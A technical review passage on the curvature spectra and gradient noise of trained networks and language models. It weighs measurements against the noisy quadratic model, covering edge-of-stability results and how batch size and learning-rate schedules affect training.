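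Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 with K-FAC, using batches of 3,000 images, and calculated the eigenvalues of K-FAC's approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix. This approximation uses two small matrices for each layer, and the layer's eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue from each matrix. If one matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and the other has 2 and 1, the layer's eigenvalues are 6, 3, 2 and 1. Plotted in descending order, the eigenvalues from all the layers lay very close to a 1/i curve, and they changed little after the first 200 training steps.

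This is weak evidence about the true spectrum. The product form is exact if a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, which is not true in general. For convolutional layers, K-FAC also assumes that the statistics are the same at every position in the image and that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues compared the spectrum with 1/i by eye, on one small network, and did not fit an exponent. They also remark that the approximate matrices had only a few small eigenvalues and that most were in the middle of the range. In an exact 1/i spectrum, half of the eigenvalues lie within a factor of two of the smallest, so the match probably fails for the smallest eigenvalues.

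K-FAC also leaves out curvature between layers. Granziol and Juarev measured the effect of this omission on the Hessian of a 28-layer Qwen language model with 600 million parameters. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, with and without the terms that connect different layers. Leaving those terms out gave an average relative error of 0.94, and the two products pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.31.

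These figures overstate the strength of any single connection, because each layer's result includes contributions from 27 others. If those contributions are independent and equal in size, each needs to be only about half the size of the layer's own to produce the measured error. The error in the products also doesn't measure how far off the eigenvalues are. The test is a good reason to distrust K-FAC spectra in general, but it doesn't show that the one for ResNet8 was wrong.

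The choice of d = 10,000 has even less support. In a 1/i spectrum, d is both the number of directions and the condition number. Zhang and colleagues matched only K-FAC's condition number, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue. The measurement gave no evidence that ResNet8 had 10,000 relevant directions.

### A deep probe of a language model

Meterez and colleagues measured the spectrum of a language model much more directly in 2026. Their transformer had 150 million parameters, or 168 million including the layers that translate between tokens and internal signals. These layers held about 10% of the parameters, as in many larger models, because the vocabulary had only 8,192 tokens. With a standard vocabulary of 50,257, they would have held 40%. The model was trained with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, with the learning rate tuned for each.

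They ran probes of depth 1,200 after 10%, 50% and 100% of training. Each time they examined the Gauss-Newton matrix and the full Hessian, with and without rescaling by Adam's preconditioner. The unscaled matrices govern training with SGD, and the rescaled ones training with Adam.

Several checks support the estimates. The method recovered the known spectra of artificial test matrices, even deep in the tail. Computing the matrix products over 100 million tokens instead of 10 million made no significant difference. A single random starting vector was enough, because each Ritz value in the tail averages over a large block of eigenvalues.

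At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum splits in two near position 8,192, which is the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors before the split, called the head, lie largely in the unembedding layer, the final matrix that gives each token a score. Predicting the next token is a classification problem with one class per token, so the head corresponds to the outliers in the spectra of image classifiers, but with thousands of classes instead of ten.

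At a batch size of 1,024, the head disappears. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, which rescales individual parameters. They argue that the curvature of the unembedding layer lines up with these parameters, so with large batches Adam can remove the curvature differences in the head completely, as preconditioning with p = 1 does in the noisy quadratic model. With small batches, Adam corrects only for the square root of the curvature, which corresponds to p = ½.

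Beyond the head, the tail of the spectrum follows a power law. The spectral exponent a is about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. At these exponents, the Gauss-Newton curvature falls by a factor of 83 between positions 100,000 and 10 million, and the Hessian curvature by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 100 under h_i = 1/i. The tail eigenvectors are spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each.

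The exponent was the same at all three batch sizes, and the spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training. Adam's preconditioner did not change the exponent either, which conflicts with the use of H^p as a stand-in for Adam. Preconditioning with p = ½ would halve the exponent throughout the spectrum, from 0.96 to 0.48. Adam instead seems to even out the curvatures in the head while leaving those in the tail as unequal as before, probably because each tail eigenvector mixes a huge number of parameters, so Adam's separate adjustments to them average out.

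The measured Gauss-Newton tail supports Zhang and colleagues' choice of exponent far better than their own evidence did. It doesn't support their choice of d = 10,000, because the power law continues to about position 10 million. Those 10 million positions cover only about 6% of the model's directions, and the curvatures of the rest are unknown. Meterez and colleagues also studied only one model size, one architecture and one optimizer.

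### Other power-law measurements

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also reports power-law Hessian spectra in well-trained image classifiers and language models. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by largely the same group, gives exponents for LeNets, which are small image classifiers. The table compares these results with the other measurements.

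| Network | Matrix | Part of the spectrum | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | K-FAC approximation | All | About 1, judged by eye |
| LeNets | Hessian | About the 1,000 largest | 1.01 to 1.10 |
| 150M language model | Gauss-Newton | Tail | 0.96 |
| 150M language model | Hessian | Tail | 0.65 |

Three of the four exponents are close to 1, but they describe different parts of the spectrum. The LeNet fits cover only the largest eigenvalues, and according to the 2022 paper, estimates of eigenvalues near zero are very inaccurate. In the language model, the thousand largest eigenvalues would all lie within the head, which Meterez and colleagues excluded from their fit. The LeNet results are therefore not evidence for or against the language-model tail.

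### How the excess loss is spread

The source exponent b describes how the excess loss is divided among the directions. On a quadratic, direction i contributes

g_i² / (2h_i),

where g_i is the component of the gradient along that eigenvector. With h = 2 and θ = 3, for example, g is 6 and the contribution is 36/4 = 9, the same as ½hθ².

To measure these contributions, Meterez and colleagues started a second Lanczos probe from the gradient instead of a random vector. The resulting weights measure how much of the gradient's squared length lies along each group of eigenvectors. The raw estimates are unstable, so the researchers smoothed them at each position over a window from half that position to twice it.

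b was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the preconditioned Hessian. These values contradict the common assumption that b is above 1, a condition that keeps the total loss finite when there are infinitely many directions. A real network has finitely many directions, so b can be lower, but the loss is then spread much more evenly across them. If b = 0.15 held across the whole spectrum, the steepest 1% of directions would account for only about 2% of the excess loss, compared with more than 99% for b = 2 and 10,000 directions.

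However, the measured exponent may not be the one in the theory, which usually describes the loss at the start of training. By the end, part of the excess loss comes from gradient noise. In the noisy quadratic model with c_i = h_i, an ideal method leaves the same noise loss, 1/(2N), in every direction it has fully learned, which corresponds to b = 0. Values of 0.1 to 0.2 at the end of training could therefore partly reflect this noise.

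Meterez and colleagues' loss curves are compatible with this explanation. In nearly all of their tuned runs, the excess loss fell approximately in inverse proportion to the number of training tokens, as theory predicts when noise dominates. They present this as support for a source exponent b below 1. But other values of b would produce the same rate if the initialization error were already small, so the loss curves alone cannot determine b.

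### Negative curvature

A convex quadratic has no negative curvatures, and the noisy quadratic model diverges if given one. With h = −1 and η = 0.01, each step multiplies the average distance from the stationary point by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance is 2.7 times its initial value.

Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian both with and without Adam's preconditioner. In the preconditioned Hessian, the largest negative eigenvalues were about as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and significantly larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first matrix of each feed-forward block.

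Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly inactive neurons are responsible for the most extreme eigenvalues. The gradients for such a neuron's parameters are almost always close to zero, so Adam's running average of their squares also shrinks towards zero. Adam's preconditioner divides by the square root of this average, which magnifies whatever curvature remains. If one parameter's average squared gradient is a million times smaller than another's, the preconditioner magnifies its curvature a thousand times more. If they are right, these eigenvalues come more from Adam's rescaling than from the shape of the loss.

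The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its tail also falls faster than the Hessian's, with an exponent of 0.96 instead of 0.65. Some of that difference could be measurement error, since the error bands are wider for the Hessian. The Lanczos method has to resolve the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum before it reaches those near zero, which roughly halves the effective depth. Without the preconditioner, the two spectra agreed well in the head at every batch size, and their tails agreed best at a batch size of 1,024.

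### Shallow probes of larger models

Granziol estimated the curvature spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of a larger model. On Wikipedia text, the most negative Ritz value was about −82,000 and the largest positive one was about 21,000. On news text, they were about −72,000 and 24,000. Granziol calls such large negative values strange for a trained model, because a large negative eigenvalue means the loss curves steeply downward in some direction. Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model.

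These probes had a depth of about 10, so they give almost no information about the tail. On Wikipedia text, nine of the ten Ritz values for the 70-billion-parameter model together had the weight of about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth, at 0.0145, represented the remaining 70 billion. On news text, the corresponding value was about 0.000001, and Granziol could not tell whether those directions were flat or only nearly flat. The probes therefore cannot show whether the smaller model's power law also holds at this scale.

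The negative eigenvalues may also depend on the text used to measure them. Granziol tested this on Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training data. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when measured on a larger sample of the model's own training data. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text from outside that data, they shrank, but large ones remained. A model near a minimum of its training loss need not be near a minimum of the loss on other text, and the training data of the 70- and 120-billion-parameter models are not public. But a mismatch between training and measurement text cannot explain all negative curvature, because Meterez and colleagues found it in a model they trained and measured on text from the same source.

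## Is real gradient noise like the noise in the model?

Zhang and colleagues set each noise variance c_i in their noisy quadratic equal to the curvature h_i and kept both constant throughout training. These are separate assumptions, because a network's noise could stay proportional to its curvature while the overall noise level rises or falls.

### Why noise might match curvature

The argument for c_i = h_i uses the Fisher matrix. This matrix is the average of ggᵀ over training inputs and randomly drawn labels, where g is the gradient of the loss and each label is drawn from the network's own predictions for that input. For the usual losses, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it measures curvature.

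SGD computes each example's gradient g from its real label, while the Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ when labels are sampled from the network's predictions. If those predictions match the true distribution of the labels, the average of ggᵀ over the data equals the Fisher matrix. The average gradient is then also zero, so the average of ggᵀ is the noise covariance.

When a model's predictions are wrong, the variance of its gradient can differ from the curvature of its loss. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability p, and a model with one parameter θ predicts heads with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient on one toss is q − 1 for heads and q for tails. Its variance is p(1 − p), while the curvature of the loss is q(1 − q). The excess loss in the table is the loss minus its value at q = p.

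| True p | Predicted q | Curvature | Noise variance | Noise ÷ curvature | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.04 |

The last row has the worst mismatch of the four, although its excess loss is small. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, proved a bound that explains this. The squared distance between the noise and curvature matrices is at most a constant times the χ² divergence, the sum of (p − q)²/q over all outcomes. Dividing by q gives great weight to outcomes with very low probability under the model, so a low loss does not guarantee that noise matches curvature.

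With squared error, the covariance of the gradient noise can be unrelated to the Hessian. If the task is to estimate the mean of a set of points, the Hessian is the identity matrix regardless of how the points are spread, while the noise covariance is the covariance of the points. But in linear regression with label errors of variance σ², the noise covariance at the minimum is σ² times the Hessian.

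### Measurements on networks

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumption on convolutional networks and a transformer. They took directions with widely differing curvatures from K-FAC's approximate curvature matrix. Along each one, they compared the variance of single-example gradients with the curvature given by the true Fisher matrix. The two agreed closely for ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 and moderately well for the transformer. This comparison does not test whether noise in different directions is uncorrelated, which the model also assumes.

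Thomas and colleagues compared the whole Hessian, noise and Fisher matrices. They shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7 × 7 grey pixels, which kept the networks small enough to calculate the matrices exactly, and trained five architectures for 750,000 steps. The Hessian and the noise matrix were not aligned at the start, but their cosine similarity soon became very high, so they were nearly proportional. The noise matrix was larger in magnitude than the Hessian, while the Fisher matrix was about the same magnitude as the Hessian.

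A constant factor between noise and curvature does little harm to the model. If c_i is ten times h_i, a batch of 1,000 has the same noise as a batch of 100 would have if c_i equalled h_i. Every curve of steps against batch size therefore keeps its shape but shifts to batches ten times larger.

A mismatch that varies between directions matters more, especially for preconditioning. Thomas and colleagues calculated how many steps it took to reach a loss of 0.01 on a quadratic with 20 directions, whose curvatures were the squares from 1 to 400. They changed how the noise was divided among the directions while keeping the total the same, and tuned the learning rate each time.

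| Noise variance c_i | SGD | Momentum | Newton's method | Sum of c_i/h_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to h_i | 2,090 | 1,743 | 29 | 0.14 |
| Equal in all directions | 1,941 | 1,727 | 315 | 1.6 |
| Proportional to 1/h_i | 1,731 | 1,705 | 2,663 | 13.6 |

The step counts for SGD and momentum hardly change, because their steady-state risk depends mainly on the total noise. Newton's method divides the noise in each direction by the curvature, so its step count grows almost in proportion to the sum of c_i/h_i. It is by far the fastest method in the first row and the slowest in the last.

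Thomas and colleagues conclude that common losses favour second-order methods such as Newton's, because the measured noise and curvature were nearly proportional. Their evidence is weak for flat directions, because the steepest directions contribute most to a cosine similarity. If the noise in the 1/i example were ten times the curvature in every direction beyond the thousandth, the cosine similarity would still be 0.98. But the sum of c_i/h_i would be nine times larger, so with small batches full preconditioning would need roughly nine times as many examples. Preconditioning's fivefold saving in the 1/i example therefore depends on the noise in directions that these measurements barely cover.

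### Noise that shrinks near the minimum

Linear regression shows why gradient noise need not be constant. With a single input x, let θ be the distance from the best weight and ε the error in the label. The gradient on one example is then x²θ − xε. The curvature x² varies between examples, which contributes multiplicative noise with variance s²θ², where s² is the variance of x². This noise grows with the distance from the minimum. The label errors contribute additive noise, whose variance c is the same everywhere.

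Putting both into the recursion for A, the mean square distance from the minimum, gives

A(t+1) = [(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B] A(t) + η²c/B,

and the steady-state risk becomes

R = ηc / (2B(2 − ηh − ηs²/(hB))).

Setting s to zero gives back the formula for constant noise. If the labels have no errors, c is zero and so is R. SGD then converges to the minimum with a fixed learning rate.

*The Power of Interpolation* proves a similar result for smooth, strongly convex losses when a single setting of the parameters minimizes the loss on every example. As before, β is the largest curvature of any one example's loss. With the learning rate

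η = B / (β + (B − 1)h_1),

the bound on the loss falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to η. For β = 100 and h_1 = 1, a batch of 10 makes 9.2 times as much progress per step as a batch of 1. A batch of 101, the critical size in this analysis, makes about 50 times as much, and a batch of 1,000 makes 91 times as much. No batch can exceed 100 times.

This critical batch size does not depend on the target loss or the size of the dataset. There is also no noise floor for learning-rate decay to lower. The same paper argues that, in this setting, plain SGD does at least as well as more complicated methods that cancel gradient noise.

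Jain and colleagues also studied least squares in 2018 and found, according to Meterez and colleagues, that the largest stable learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size up to a critical batch size.

Language models trained on fresh text cannot fit every example, because the same passage can continue in many ways. Meterez and colleagues fitted a minimum loss of about 2.5 to their 150-million-parameter runs, so a lot of noise remains however long training lasts. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the noise variance is approximately 2h_i times the total loss, including the part that no weights can remove. Once the removable part is small compared with the rest, the noise is nearly constant. If language models behave similarly, additive noise is a reasonable approximation late in training but a worse one at the start.

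In language models, the measured critical batch size grows as the loss falls. Purely multiplicative noise would keep it fixed, so the growth suggests that the gradient noise in these models is not purely multiplicative. An image classifier trained repeatedly on the same dataset until it fits every example is closer to the multiplicative case.

### How noise limits the learning rate

Additive noise leaves the stability limit on η at 2/h_1 for every batch size. Multiplicative noise adds a limit of its own, because a larger distance from the minimum produces more noise, which can increase the distance further. In one direction, the recursion is stable only if

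η < 2h / (h² + s²/B).

For large batches, the largest stable learning rate is the usual 2/h. For small batches, the s² term dominates and the condition becomes η/B < 2h/s², so halving the batch size halves the largest stable learning rate.

With many directions, distance from the minimum in one direction creates noise in the others too. If the 1/i example came from linear regression with Gaussian inputs and error-free labels, η/B would have to stay below about 2/Σh_i, or 0.2. Training with B = 1 and η = 1 would then diverge, although it is stable under constant noise. The limit on η is about 0.2B here and 2 under constant noise, and the two are equal at a batch size of about 10.

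*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2024) gives the exact limit for a quadratic with any number of directions, d, provided that no example's loss has negative curvature. The condition involves a matrix with d² rows, which is too large to evaluate directly for a large network. Applying the one-direction formula above to the steepest direction gives a simpler upper bound, but the true limit can be lower.

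Mulayoff and Michaeli also proved that reducing the batch size never raises the stability limit, and that additive noise does not change it. For a large dataset, SGD with batch size B has the same limit as a method that usually takes a step on the whole dataset but, with probability about 1/B, uses one random example instead. They infer that training with moderate batches is almost as stable as training on the full dataset.

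What counts as a moderate batch size depends on how much the examples differ in curvature. The one-direction limit reaches half its full-batch value of 2/h when B = s²/h². If half the examples have curvature 1 and half have curvature 3, this ratio is 0.25, and a batch size of 1 allows 80% of the full-batch learning rate. But if only one example in a thousand has any curvature in a direction, the ratio is 999. In a language model, a word that appears in few training sequences could create such a direction.

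Mulayoff and Michaeli tested their theory on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on part of MNIST with squared error. They started from large weights, where the curvature was too high for stability, and gradually raised the learning rate η so that training moved to the nearest stable minimum. At batch sizes of 32 and above, the largest curvature of that minimum was almost exactly 2/η. Smaller batches ended at flatter minima. At batch sizes of 1 and 2, a lower bound on the exact stability measure also reached 2/η over a wide range of learning rates, confirming that these runs were at the predicted limit. Because the experiment deliberately pushed training to the limit, it tests the formula but does not show that ordinary training ends up there.

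### Average and typical runs

These limits concern the average of θ² over all possible runs, but a typical run can behave very differently. In an example from Meterez and colleagues, each step uses one of two equally likely losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ², with a learning rate of 1. A step on the flatter loss multiplies θ by 1 − 1 = 0, and a step on the steeper one multiplies it by 1 − 3 = −2.

Starting from θ = 1, a run reaches zero as soon as it draws the flatter loss, and stays there. Only one run in 1,024 draws the steeper loss ten times in a row. That run has θ = 1,024 and θ² of about a million, so the average of θ² over all runs is 1,024. After t steps the average is 2^t, so it grows without limit even though almost every run has converged.

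The two criteria are called mean-square stability, which requires the average of θ² to stay finite, and Lyapunov stability, which concerns the average of log |θ|. The example is stable only in the Lyapunov sense. Its curvature has mean 2 and variance 1, so the formula above gives a mean-square stability limit of η = 0.8 for a batch size of 1.

A typical run can converge where gradient descent on the whole dataset diverges. At η = 1.1, the full gradient multiplies θ by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 at every step. Single-example steps multiply it by −0.1 or −2.3, so a typical run roughly halves its distance from the minimum per step. However, Mulayoff and Michaeli note that extensive experiments by other researchers did not find SGD converging far beyond gradient descent's step-size limit.

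The noisy quadratic model's formulas give the average loss, which is a fair guide to a typical run if the noise is additive and has finite variance. But if there is strong multiplicative noise, a few rare runs can dominate the average, and someone who does only one or two runs would probably not see them.

### Stability tests on language models

With exact gradients, training often brings the largest curvature close to 2/η. Training is then at the edge of stability, where a slightly higher learning rate would make it diverge on the local quadratic. With small batches there could also be a stochastic edge of stability, where η/B is close to its limit and a smaller batch would also cause divergence.

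Meterez and colleagues looked for both edges in the language model whose spectrum they had measured. At the same checkpoints and batch sizes (1, 64 and 1,024 sequences), they replaced the loss with a Gauss-Newton quadratic for each minibatch and froze Adam's preconditioner. They then ran preconditioned SGD on these quadratics for a further 10% of the training tokens. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size each by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4, except that they could not reduce a batch of 1. They ran each combination with ten random orders of the data and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100.

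Varying both the learning rate η and the batch size B separates the two kinds of instability. If η/B sets the limit, doubling both doesn't affect stability, and the stability boundary runs diagonally across a grid of the two settings. If only η matters, the boundary stays at the same learning rate for every batch size.

For the models trained with cosine decay, the boundary was diagonal at batch sizes of 1 and 64 and straight at 1,024. The original settings were not always stable, but halving the learning rate always made them stable, so most of training was within a factor of two of the limit. With a constant learning rate, the 1,024-sequence run was near both limits at once.

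In some cases training was stable at the original η and B but diverged when both were halved. This does not fit the mean-square criterion, under which lowering η without raising η/B cannot cause divergence. Meterez and colleagues suggest that training was stable in the typical sense but not on average.

### The disagreement about small batches

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, reached a different conclusion about small batches. They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW training runs, using models of 43 to 787 million parameters. They used the full Hessian and added a penalty just strong enough to cancel its most negative curvature. From each checkpoint, they ran the optimizer on the resulting quadratics at several learning rates and recorded the lowest rate at which the parameters moved past a set distance.

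At many checkpoints, this critical rate was close to the rate used in training. On one small model, training was at the edge of stability for more of the run with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with 256. After the early part of training, simulations with batches below a threshold size stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. Across five datasets, this threshold was higher where the critical batch size was higher. Cai and colleagues conclude that the edge of stability is common but disappears when batches are small enough.

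The noisy quadratic with constant noise predicts the same thing, because its best learning rate is near 2/h_1 only with large batches. A stochastic edge at small batch sizes requires multiplicative noise, so resolving the disagreement would help determine which kind of noise language models have.

Meterez and colleagues raise two objections to the tests in an earlier version of Cai and colleagues' work. The tests varied only the learning rate η, so they could not show whether an instability came from η or from η/B. They also ran for at most 50 steps, which covers very little text when batches are small. In Meterez and colleagues' own tests, 10% of training takes about 290 steps at a batch size of 1,024, 4,600 at 64 and 290,000 at 1.

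A one-direction example shows why the number of steps matters. For exact gradients with h = 1, the learning rate limit is η = 2. Doubling that rate multiplies θ² by 9 per step, so the divergence is obvious almost at once. If multiplicative noise with s²/B = 199 lowers the limit to η = 0.01, doubling the rate to 0.02 multiplies the average of θ² by only 1.04 per step. The average grows sevenfold after 50 steps, which a test could easily miss, but by a factor of about 300 million after 500 steps.

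The October 2026 version of Cai and colleagues' paper still uses a fixed number of steps and does not answer this objection. Its definition of the edge includes differences in curvature between batches, so a longer test of the same kind could detect a stochastic edge. Their threshold may mark the batch size at which the limit on η takes over from the limit on η/B. That would fit the results of Meterez and colleagues, who found, on the same FineWeb text, a diagonal boundary with batches of 64 sequences and a straight one with batches of 1,024. On present evidence, the stochastic edge at small batch sizes is likely real, but Meterez and colleagues tested it on only one model size and had to remove some of the data first.

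### Rare tokens and heavy tails

Before their stability tests, Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature. Without this step, nearly every combination of learning rate and batch size diverged after a single huge spike.

They trace the spikes to rare tokens and to nearly inactive neurons, which they also suspect of causing the extreme Hessian eigenvalues. When a token returns after a long absence, a frozen preconditioner divides its gradient by a number close to zero. In ordinary training, Adam's average also includes the new gradient, which limits the step. These sequences therefore had to be removed partly because the test freezes the preconditioner, and the spikes do not mean that real training was about to diverge.

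Noise is heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution, sometimes so common that the variance is infinite. Multiplicative noise can produce heavy tails even if no single gradient error is extreme. In the example with losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ², suppose label errors also add noise of size about 1 at each step. A run of k draws of the steeper loss has probability 2^(−k) and moves θ to a distance of about 2^k from the minimum. The probability that |θ| exceeds 1,000 is then roughly one in a thousand, and the variance of θ is infinite.

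The noisy quadratic model can't be used if the gradient noise has infinite variance. The expected loss is then infinite too, and the rule that a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B is meaningless.

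## For how long is real training close to quadratic?

Even with the right curvatures and noise, a noisy quadratic model describes training only while the shape of the loss stays the same. Meterez and colleagues measured how long that lasts in the 150-million-parameter language model whose curvature spectrum they had probed.

### Training on a substitute loss

Meterez and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 10% of the run. From each checkpoint they trained for another 10% of the original budget on a substitute for the true loss. One substitute linearizes the network around the checkpoint and keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other also expands the cross-entropy to second order, which gives the Gauss-Newton quadratic. They kept everything else from the original run, including the learning-rate schedule and Adam's running averages. They then measured the real network's validation loss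 at the resulting parameters.

They count a substitute as accurate while

|substitute run's loss − original run's loss| ≤ 10% of the original run's improvement since the checkpoint.

For example, if the original run lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.90, the substitute run has to end between 2.89 and 2.91. The table shows how long each substitute stayed accurate, as a percentage of the whole training run. The maximum is 10, because each test covered 10% of training.

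| Batch size (sequences) | Substitute | From 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized network | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
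| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

At a batch size of 64, the quadratic lasted at most 0.3% of training, or about 150 steps, from each checkpoint up to 60%. From the 90% checkpoint it lasted 8.4%, or about 3,800 steps. All the entries are multiples of roughly 0.32%, so a zero probably means that the quadratic had already failed at the first measurement.

In the middle of training, the linearized network usually stayed close to real training for longer than the quadratic did. Meterez and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that the curvature of cross-entropy changes with the prediction, as in the biased-coin example. The linearized network keeps this effect, while the quadratic fixes the curvature at its starting value. Early in training, both substitutes diverged from real training almost immediately, so the main cause there must be that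 the network itself is far from linear.

The test covers the shape of the loss but not the usual noisy quadratic model's assumption that gradient noise is constant. Each minibatch had its own quadratic, so the noise could still vary with position.

The result also depends on using the Gauss-Newton matrix. Cai and colleagues found that the full second-order expansion, which includes negative curvatures, diverges at every learning rate, while real training remains stable. After warmup, the most negative curvature in their models was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one, but even that is enough to make the approximation fail. If η is close to 2/h_1, plain SGD multiplies the distance along a direction of curvature −0.1h_1 by about 1.2 at every step, so the distance grows roughly a thousandfold in 38 steps.

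### Why the fit improves late in training

These runs used cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate, so the rate was about 47% of its peak at the 60% checkpoint, 21% at 80% and 13% at 90%. The parameters therefore move less late in training and stay longer in the region where the quadratic is accurate.

The runs with a constant learning rate support this explanation. When Meterez and colleagues repeated the test on runs that used weight averaging instead of decay, the substitutes tracked the original very poorly. More training alone evidently does not make the loss look quadratic. The researchers suspect the fit is poor because constant-rate runs stay at the edge of stability.

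Cai and colleagues found that after an abrupt cut in the learning rate, their local quadratics diverged only at a learning rate well above the new training rate. This threshold sometimes drifted back down to the training rate, but after a large enough cut it stayed higher for the rest of the run.

### A chain of quadratics is not one quadratic

The evidence supports describing the last part of a decayed run as a short chain of quadratics. At a batch size of 64, two quadratics would roughly cover the final 10% of training, while covering training from 10% to 60% with the same accuracy would take more than 150.

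The batch-size predictions make a much stronger assumption, that the loss is a single quadratic from the first step to the last. Similar curvatures along the chain would not be enough to justify this, because the directions can change too. For example, gradient descent on the loss ½(100x² + y²), starting at x = y = 1 with learning rate η = 0.01, needs 459 steps to bring y within 0.01 of the minimum. If the two curvatures swap places after the first step, the curvature spectrum stays the same, but the second step removes all the remaining error.

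### Curvature that rises to meet the learning rate

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the largest curvature, h_1, while training with exact gradients. While h_1 was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which is called progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

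When they trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with nearly infinitesimal steps, h_1 grew from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while training at η = 0.16 took 329.

On a fixed quadratic, h_1 limits the learning rate, but in these experiments the learning rate also limits h_1. Cohen and colleagues showed this by cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 after a small network had reached the edge. h_1 immediately began to rise again, and stopped when training was back at the edge. They also found that setting η to 1/h_1 at every step, the usual recommendation for a quadratic, did much worse than keeping η fixed at 1 divided by the initial h_1.

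Gradient descent on a quadratic with h_1 above 2/η would diverge, so something outside the quadratic must keep real training stable. According to Meterez and colleagues, Damian and colleagues proposed a mechanism in 2022 that relies on the cubic term of the loss. A toy loss ½hx², in which h is also a trainable parameter, shows how this can work. With η = 0.1, x is unstable if h exceeds 20. If x starts at 1 and h at 21, x at first jumps from side to side with growing swings. But the slope with respect to h is ½x², so every swing also lowers h. After ten steps h is below 20, and the swings, which would grow forever if h were fixed at 21, begin to shrink.

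Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports more sharpening with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. Batch size matters most here, because in the noisy quadratic model it changes only the noise.

### Early flattening in language models

Curvature changes differently early in language model training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters and found that the largest curvatures were very low at initialization, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply early in training.

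This offers a reason for learning-rate warmup. Shortening warmup to 16 steps made the loss spike and then stall, and higher peak learning rates produced higher spikes. The same happened with Muon, so Adam is not the only cause. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate over an eightfold range, but doubling the peak again did not increase it.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile early flattening with progressive sharpening. Its curvature measure is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step along the current update would raise the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, this measure is an average of the curvatures, weighted by the squared gradient in each direction, so it cannot exceed the largest curvature, h_1.

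In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, this measure fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through a further stage of 50 billion tokens. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, and a falling learning rate raises the stability limit on curvature. Curvature also moved in the opposite direction to the learning rate in smaller models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. It fell during warmup, levelled off while the rate was constant and rose during the decay.

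*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) similarly reports that sharpening occurs only if the level at which h_1 settles is above its initial value and the effective learning rate is small enough to allow the rise. In both flattening and sharpening, h_1 can therefore be moving towards a level that depends on the learning rate.

### Batch size and the width of the basin

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that batch size affects the shape of the loss around the parameters later in training. They trained the 170-million-parameter model for 20,480 steps at a constant learning rate, with batches of 0.49M to 7.8M tokens. Runs with small batches ended in wide basins, where the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away, while runs with large batches ended at lower losses in narrower basins.

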